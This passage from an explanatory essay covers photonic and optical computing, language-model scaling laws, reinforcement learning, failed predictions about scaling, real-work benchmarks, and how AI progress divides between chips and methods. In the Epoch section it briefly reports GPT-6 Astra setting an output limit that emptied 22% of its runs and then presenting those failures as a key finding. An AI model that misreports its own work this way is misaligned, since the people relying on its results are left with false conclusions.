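| Microsoft, from Kalinin and colleagues | 256 | 9 bits | about 0.03 | 500, projected for a far larger machine |
| Heidelberg, from Meyer and colleagues | 27 | 3–19% error | 0.054, projected | 0.022, projected |
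| *LightIN* | 16 | 6.2 bits | 1.9 | about 1.1 |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | | 16-bit | 990 | 1.4 |

The speeds for PACE and Microsoft's machine are calculated from their array sizes and the time per pass. None of the photonic demonstrations ran a model close to the size of current language models.

### Light between chips

Light is already widely used to carry data between chips. A 10-gigahertz electrical signal fades about 10,000 times faster with distance than an optical one, by McMahon's rough comparison. But converting the signal to light and back takes energy and space, so light is worth using only over long enough distances. Optical links therefore connected distant machines first, then racks in a data centre, and more recently chips. Intel began selling optical transceivers made with silicon lasers in 2016, ten years after the Santa Barbara announcement. Google's TPU v4 supercomputers,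 in service since 2020, connect up to 4,096 AI chips through switches that redirect light with tiny mirrors. Light has thus helped to train large AI systems, although electronic chips did the arithmetic.

Lightmatter now puts connecting chips with light ahead of computing with it. It opened its announcement of the photonic processor by saying that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips", and presented optical arithmetic as something for the future. The company has a commercial reason to say this, since it sells an optical interconnect, but it also had a working processor to sell and chose to concentrate on links.

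A result from Peking University shows how easily people confuse using light to compute with using light to connect chips. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports a large gain in AI speed. The underlying paper, *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that used light only to connect five programmable electronic chips, at 400 gigabits per second. Each chip ran one layer of a five-layer network that removes noise from pictures, and passed its results straight to the next chip. The system processed 1,000 small pictures in 105 microseconds, 149 times faster than a single graphics processor.

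The links worked well, since the electronic chips were busy about 95% of the time. The comparison with the graphics processor is much weaker. At its peak speed, that processor could finish the task's 196 million operations in about 12 microseconds, yet it took 15,643 microseconds. Tao and colleagues attribute the delay to the memory wall, but all five layers together read and write only about 41 megabytes of picture data, which a card with a modest 250 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth could move in about 160 microseconds. Most of the delay must have come from something else, perhaps the overhead of starting many small jobs.

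### The case for optical processors

Those who still expect optical processors to beat electronic ones don't deny these problems. McMahon gives three reasons why the outcome could differ from the 1980s: neural networks are now important enough to justify special hardware, electronic chips no longer improve as fast as their users want, and optical parts have become far better. Optical machines can also use all three dimensions, as Microsoft's does, which is hard for electronic chips because they overheat.

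The advantage should also grow with the size of the matrix, because the number of multiplications increases with its area and the number of converters only with its width. Meyer and colleagues expect their chip's efficiency to rise for this reason. Their prototype does 27 multiplications with 12 inputs and outputs, or 2.25 for each. A 128-by-128 core would do 64 per input or output, which by a rough estimate would raise the efficiency from 0.022 to 0.63 trillion operations per joule if converters get no better. That isn't far from what Lightmatter achieved with cores of this size. Meyer and colleagues cite about 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200 at 8 bits, with half the weights zero. By the same estimate, a photonic core would have to be about 1,150 numbers wide to match the H200, nine times as wide as Lightmatter's. The required width would fall with better converters and rise with better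 electronic chips.

Liu and colleagues, whose company sells these processors, are more confident. They predict gains of several orders of magnitude in speed and efficiency, and describe the remaining problems as "critical opportunities for innovation". Investors seem confident too. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, reports that Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in April 2026, and that the company claims the first large-scale deployment of hybrid optical-electronic computing. The Chinese government has another reason to pursue optical computing, because export controls limit the country's access to the best electronic chips. But even the director of the new Shanghai laboratory that Jiang describes says fundamental scientific problems remain.

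Aalto University's *AI at the speed of light just became a possibility* presents a new optical method for multiplying arrays of numbers as a step towards hardware for artificial general intelligence. One of the researchers, quoted by SciTechDaily, expects major companies to add the method to their platforms within three to five years. If that happens, the platforms will do the same arithmetic as today's chips more efficiently.

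Most of these processors also run only networks that electronic computers have already trained. Training usually needs higher precision, and it constantly changes the weights, which is the worst case for a photonic chip. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) describes a way around this. Backpropagation carries the error back through the layers one at a time, using the network's own weights. The paper's method instead multiplies the error by a random matrix and sends the result to every layer at once. The network's weights gradually adjust until this random feedback becomes useful. The random matrix never changes, so it doesn't need to be reloaded, and light can multiply by very large ones. McMahon notes that shining a beam through white paint multiplies by a random matrix more than a million numbers wide.

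## How more computation became more capable AI

Cheaper arithmetic, whether from transistors or light, improves AI only if there is a method that can use it to make programs more capable. Neither side of the 2006 dispute had such a method. Hall could estimate what a teraop would cost in 2020, but not how much more a program could do with a thousand times as many teraops. By 2020, researchers could partly estimate this for one kind of program.

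### Learning to predict text

The program is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nobody has to label the training examples, because the text contains the right answer. Many kinds of knowledge also improve the predictions. A network that can multiply is better at predicting what follows "17 × 24 =", and one that can follow an argument is better at predicting the last line of a proof.

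At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible token. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth. Researchers average this error over a large amount of text that the network was not trained on.

The average error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

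error = floor + constant × compute^(−a).

- The floor is the error that even a perfect predictor would make. Nobody can be sure whether the next word after "I had lunch with" is "Anna" or "Tom".
- The constant depends on the kind of text, the way the developer divides it into tokens, and the network's design.
- Compute here covers training only, and the formula assumes that the developer divides it sensibly between a larger network and more text.
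- The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute pays off.

Only the part above the floor can shrink, so researchers call it the reducible error. With a = 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%.

| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible error, a = 0.05 | Cut in reducible error, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11% | 29% |
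| 1,000-fold | 29% | 65% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 87% |

These returns diminish steeply. A developer who wants the same proportional improvement again has to multiply the compute again, which is why hardware matters so much.

### How researchers found the law

Earlier work had already suggested that error falls predictably, a finding that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) credits to a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the effect for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Google researchers had published the transformer, a network design, in 2017. A transformer can draw on every earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one, and it can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips.

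Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. Total error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered. One with six wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. The formula included no minimum error, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the error reaches zero.

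Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, which turned out to be wrong, and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They blamed the difference partly on the step size, which shrinks during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so measurements taken partway through a run, before the steps had shrunk, made shorter training look worse than it was. Many of their networks were also very small.

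Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effects of size and data:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the floor, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little training text. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then tested the advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size.

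| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total, with the floor of 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests and cost less to run.

When a developer divides compute optimally, this formula makes the reducible error fall with an exponent of αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.15. Kaplan and colleagues got the earlier exponent of 0.05 by fitting the total error, which helps reconcile the two figures. If a third of the total error is reducible, an exponent of 0.15 for that third gives an exponent of about 0.05 for the total.

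The constants are less certain than the general pattern. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and calculated that the published margins of error were far too narrow to have come from a few hundred training runs. Its own fit put the floor at about 1.82, which would place Chinchilla much closer to the floor than the original estimate implied, so it is uncertain how much reducible error is left. The rate of improvement also varies with the type of data. Models trained on recorded speech follow the same kind of law, but *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* found that their language ability improves up to a thousand times more slowly with compute than that of text models.

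These experiments nearly test claim (a), that known methods on faster hardware are enough. Error kept falling without leveling off. But the transformer dates from 2017, so the result doesn't support (a) if "known methods" means those known in 2006. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a design from the 1990s. LSTMs matched transformers on the first words of a passage but fell behind on later words, where there was more preceding text to use.

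### Small falls in error and new abilities

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of a model's size or training text lowers its error by only a few percent. Chinchilla's predicted error was about 3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points better than Gopher.

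One reason is that small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. For a 500-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from under 1% to 61%. A user who sees only the finished work would think the model had gained a new ability.

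Another reason is that rare but important tokens have little effect on the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic well enough to raise the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 99%. The error on that token falls by about 2.3, but the average error falls by only 0.00023, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the total, which barely moves the curve.

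The same example shows why nobody can predict particular abilities from the curve. A given fall in average error might come from better arithmetic, better spelling of Polish surnames, or slight improvements everywhere. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the version with 13 billion weights got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80% right. No formula had predicted that jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the improvement looks gradual if each correct digit earns credit. That explanation seems right, but people often need the whole answer to be correct, so the jump still matters to them.

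### Learning from checked attempts

Until about 2024, developers spent most of their training compute on predicting text. Since then they have spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts that succeeded, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely. The checker might compare the model's numerical answer with the known one, or run a program the model wrote to see whether it works. Training on text mostly teaches a model to write what people would write, but reinforcement learning can strengthen a line of reasoning that no person has written down.

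In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a finished language model further, using only automatic checks. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. It also began to write much longer chains of reasoning, because longer chains succeeded more often.

Longer reasoning takes more compute each time someone uses the model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that scores rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer. On the same kind of contest, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

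Extra attempts help far more if something can recognise a correct one. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 tries with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and in 500 tries with probability 99%. With a reliable checker, the user can keep the one good attempt and throw away the rest. Without one, the good attempt is lost among hundreds of bad ones.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models compute for longer when they are used, but that more compute in initial training was still improving models too. OpenAI likewise credits its 2026 model *GPT-6 Astra* to research and investment in both text prediction and reinforcement learning. The scaling law for text therefore describes only part of what developers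 now gain from compute. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, but they depend heavily on which problems the developer chooses and how good the checker is.

### The bitter lesson

The best general argument for compute comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributes this ultimately to the exponentially falling cost of computation.

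Researchers miss this because a typical project ends before computers improve much. In that time, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works for a while, but the built-in knowledge doesn't improve when the computers do, and it often makes the program too complicated to benefit from them. Meanwhile somebody runs a simpler program, based on search or learning, on a much larger machine. Sutton's cases were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, methods that relied on computation beat those with built-in human knowledge. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the researchers who had built in that knowledge were disappointed.

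One objection is that faster chips weren't enough, because people also had to invent methods that exploit compute, such as backpropagation, transformers and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. It is also easy to identify the successful methods in hindsight. Exhaustive search is completely general and can use any amount of compute, but it makes almost no progress on most hard problems. LSTMs were general learning methods too, but they used long passages poorly. The lesson holds only for general methods that scale well, and researchers usually find out which those are by trying them.

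Sutton had partly anticipated this. His essay asks researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world for themselves. Read this way, the essay is advice about which ideas to look for, and it fits claim (b), that hardware is the main obstacle, better than claim (a). Cheap compute let researchers find out which methods scale, and Kaplan and colleagues, for example, could not have produced their scaling curves on the machines of 2006.

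Large language models are also an awkward example of the lesson, because they start from an enormous amount of human writing. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were a clear case of it and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that compute plus general methods "keeps winning" but asked where that pattern ends and whether the problems beyond that point will need different tools.

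### Predictions that scaling would stop short

Several critics who had seen GPT-3 or its successors still expected the approach to run out. Some of them were specific enough to check.

- **January 2022.** Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were a "GPT-5000". Language models were answering questions of this kind correctly within about a year.
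- **March 2022.** The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the magazine *Nautilus* that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and might already be reaching the limits of scaling. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything.
- **May 2022.** Marcus listed things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the most difficult in mathematics, in 30 hours. Another item, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, still looks safe.
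- **June 2024.** François Chollet, who designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test reasoning about unfamiliar rules, argued that larger language models would not master them. GPT-4o scored about 5%. Six months later OpenAI's o3 reached 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the third version of the test.
- **December 2024.** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped to train AlexNet, told a conference that pre-training (the initial training on text) "as we know it" would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. Developers did turn to other kinds of training, but Bengio and colleagues found more than a year later that extra compute in the initial training still helped.
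- **January 2025.** Marcus predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would be overpromoted and unreliable throughout 2025. On the evidence of the Remote Labor Index, described below, this was correct.
- **March 2025.** LeCun said that scaling up language models would not by itself produce human-level AI. Nothing has refuted this.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

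Most of the predictions about specific mental tasks soon failed, while the broader ones have survived, partly because they can be reinterpreted. Chollet could fairly reply that o3 was more than a larger language model, since it had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and searched at length for each answer. But reinforcement learning and search are also general methods that use compute, and researchers needed only a few years to add them.

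In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a feat beyond any that these critics had thought to rule out. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A specialist's guidance clearly helped, so the proof does not show that a model could have done it unaided. But it does refute one form of the objection from missing insight, that systems which learn from existing text can only rearrange what people already know.

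Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. That month, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on about 21%.

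In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. We would expect this pattern because a modest gain at each step of a long task could double the number of large projects that succeed.

Even so, Fable 5.2 failed on nearly 60% of projects. The human standard is slightly below 100%, because a second freelancer would not always match the first one's work.

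### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI, which had followed AI progress mainly through benchmarks, began testing models on its own staff's work in 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Graders check each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average.

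This does not mean that the models did 65% of the job. They may have met the easier requirements, and Hong and colleagues say every result would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having examples of Epoch's style, whereas a staff designer drew a simple one.

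The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

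The result is strong evidence that high benchmark scores overstate how much work a model can take over, but weaker evidence of a lasting limit. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and staff had partly handed the work over. If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Models are also held to the standard of a specialist research group, which most people would not meet.

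Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt AI research from start to finish, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but more on some tasks than others. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they think these give a misleading picture of how AI performs on open-ended work.

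Current training methods make such a gap likely. Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of many attempts both require a way to check the results. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof in seconds, but no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. People can judge that, but their judgments are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, met the same difficulty in a milder form. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read the surviving material, built a website covering 35 major works and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed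 it out, but had not detected any of them itself.

The gap may be growing, but AI has also improved at open-ended work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges to assess finished projects, rose more than 16-fold in 13 months. Those projects come with a client's brief, which makes them easier to define than a research agenda. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress before 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate, and these results do not narrow that range much.

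### Whether AI has reached human level

The answer depends on the definition, and some of the thresholds are much lower than others.

| Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's Turing test | Met in a short form. The longer form is unsettled. |
| Mollick's: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", in Mollick's judgement |
| Nearly all intellectual work that people can do, at least as well | Not met |
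| McCarthy's aim: achieving goals in the world as well as people do | Not met |
| Bostrom's superintelligence: far better than the best people in practically every field | Not met |

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute Turing tests took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Kurzweil has a public bet, running to 2029, on a harder version of the test that gives each judge two hours.

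Some people in the industry think machines have already reached the general threshold. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said so when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Whether they meet the definition used here depends on the words "nearly all". Public models surpass almost everyone at mathematics and at many programming tasks, but they failed most of the Remote Labor Index and every remaining task in Epoch's test. The models also differ in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model that set Epoch's record in mathematics trailed an older rival at software.

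Much intellectual work has no test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 AI benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American occupations. Mercor sells services to AI developers and gains from demand for more tests. Many of the missing tasks are manual, but the benchmarks covered only 12 of 89 occupations among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education, where most of the work is intellectual. Tests of public models also don't cover the models that companies keep private, such as the one that found the 3-SAT algorithm.

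## How much of the growth came from better chips

Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. The 1,700-fold rise from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was possible only because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer. Better methods got more out of each operation as well.

### Dividing the growth in training compute

The computation in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilization,

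where utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three grew from 2018 on, using models that ranked among the ten largest of their time. Growth rates multiply, so dividing the credit takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 = 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294.

The share due to faster chips is then 0.344 / 1.294 ≈ 27%.

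| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% | 8-fold |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% | 23-fold |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 33% | 13-fold |
| All three multiplied | 3.65-fold | | about 2,300-fold |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17-fold | | about 5,300-fold |

The last two rows disagree because the figures missing from Epoch's data vary from model to model. Among models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilization may have added a little to the growth. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the models for which Epoch has it, but there are only 22 of them.

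Over six years, faster chips would have given developers 8 times as much compute if the number of chips and the training time had stayed fixed. Without faster chips, growth in everything else would have given them about 300 times as much. By the scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, the 8-fold increase cuts the reducible error by 27%, the 300-fold increase by 57%, and both together by 69%. By this estimate, AI would have progressed only somewhat more slowly without better chips.

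The 27% figure understates the contribution of better chips because it leaves out their effect on how many chips were bought. Buyers would have bought fewer if each one had done less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the leading AI machine of 2019, which had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, with xAI's Colossus of March 2025, which had 200,000 newer chips and was more than 50 times as fast. Matching Colossus with V100s would have taken about 1.6 million of them. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and at 2019 energy efficiency it would have needed roughly 1,800. It seems unlikely that xAI would have built a machine that needed that many chips or that much power. Nobody has measured how many of the purchases depended on the chips being better.

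Other measurements give a higher or lower share. The starting date matters because Nvidia introduced its matrix units in 2017. If Epoch starts in that year, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, which would raise its share to about a third. Pilz and colleagues divide the growth of the leading machines evenly between more chips and faster ones, at 1.6-fold a year each. They leave out training time, which isn't a property of the machine, and their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity.

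A calculation from prices gives a similar result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, puts annual growth at 1.5-fold for computation per dollar and 2.5-fold for spending on hardware. On these figures, better hardware accounts for about 31% of the growth in computation. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

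In 2006 Hall expected falling prices to account for nearly all of this growth. The annual doubling in price-performance he expected would have made computation 64 times cheaper in six years. At the rate Epoch AI uses, 1.35-fold a year, it became about 6 times cheaper, and higher spending by companies more than made up the difference.

### Where better methods came from

A better method lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. A method that needs a tenth as much compute as the old one is a tenfold improvement. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared hundreds of language models and estimated that methods had improved 22,000-fold by this measure between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used rose about ten-million-fold over the same period.

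Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They ran an ablation, replacing parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured. The improvements overlap, so adding one leaves less for the next to fix.

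Gundlach and colleagues used other people's estimates for the improvements that were hard to test this way. They allowed a factor of 3 for better training text, about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The total came to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

They then trained the LSTM and the transformer at a range of sizes, and most of the missing gain seemed to come from scale. To reach a fairly easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's error falls along a steeper curve, so its advantage widens as both networks grow. If the reducible error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute, then

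gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

With illustrative exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, the gain over the old method grows as the cube root of compute, so a thousand times as much compute makes the gain ten times larger. A developer could therefore increase the gain by buying more chips, without inventing anything.

The choice of rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training text also matters more at large scale. Kaplan's rule and the later Chinchilla rule give nearly the same balance for small models but different ones for large models. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and reconstructed most of the gain.

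| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but that figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because the labs with the most compute also tended to have the best methods.

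The weakness of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. None of the networks had more than 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent of the gain changes the result by a factor of (10^5)^0.1 ≈ 3.2. The study may also have understated how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that transformers scale better is fairly safe, since Kaplan and colleagues had also found LSTMs falling behind on long passages, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

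Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training text, which may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best-known open recipe for building a model and the public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and combined them. With 10^19 FLOP of training, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer recipe only a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025, developers were filtering the whole public web, in some cases with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han's experiments were also small, and they suspect that a large model gains less from careful selection because it has the capacity to learn from almost anything.

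### The share of progress due to chips

Falling error is only a proxy for what people want from AI. Two studies measured ability more directly and estimated how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

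where b measures the quality of a model's methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k differed quite a lot between three generations of Meta's models. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so methods contributed about 54% of the increase and compute 46%.

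Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, instead had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their professions, each with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to methods. Merali estimates the methods share from the models' release dates, so it includes anything else that improved over time. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants used a plain chat window, so the results would leave out much of what newer models can do.

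Both studies count better chips together with more chips and longer training. Multiplying each study's compute share by Epoch's 27% gives a rough estimate for better chips alone. Genewein and colleagues' rates give another estimate, if methods improve threefold a year as they assume.

| Estimate | Measure of progress | Methods | Compute | Better chips, as part of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests | 54% | 46% | about 12% |
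| Merali | Time to finish professional tasks | 44% | 56% | about 15% |
| Genewein and colleagues | Compute adjusted for better methods | 45% | 55% | about 17% |

The close agreement is partly luck. The range Ho, Denain and colleagues give for methods alone would allow methods to account for anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths of the progress. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for better chips to be the main direct cause of recent progress.

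### Why the shares can mislead

All three rows assume that compute and methods contribute separately. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they assumed that a better method helps equally at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better methods help more at larger scales, and much of the gain these studies credit to methods exists only because developers had enormous machines. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in under a minute, a decade of better methods gave perhaps a 20-fold gain. Ten years of Moore's law gave a 32-fold gain. A researcher with a small budget therefore gained more from chips than from methods, while the largest companies gained thousands of times from methods.

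In their clearest example, a company invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

Finding better methods also takes compute. A method that helps mainly at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test, so a laboratory without large machines may discard it. Researchers needed more than 400 training runs to fit the curves that corrected Kaplan's advice. Developers also use compute when they have finished models write training text for new ones.

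The gains from better chips also depended on research into model design. Patel and Han think better designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters grow, calculations overflow, memory runs out and training becomes too slow to finish, and much research consists of fixing such failures. Without that research, companies would have had little use for 100,000 chips, however cheap.

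This counts against claim (a), that faster hardware is enough for methods already known, because 2023's compute spent on 2012's designs would have achieved far less. The 12 to 17% understates the evidence for claim (b), that hardware is the main obstacle, because some of the methods were worth finding only once the hardware existed. But the transformer accounts for most of the reconstructed gain, and although more compute made it more valuable, someone still had to invent it.

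### AI that speeds up AI research

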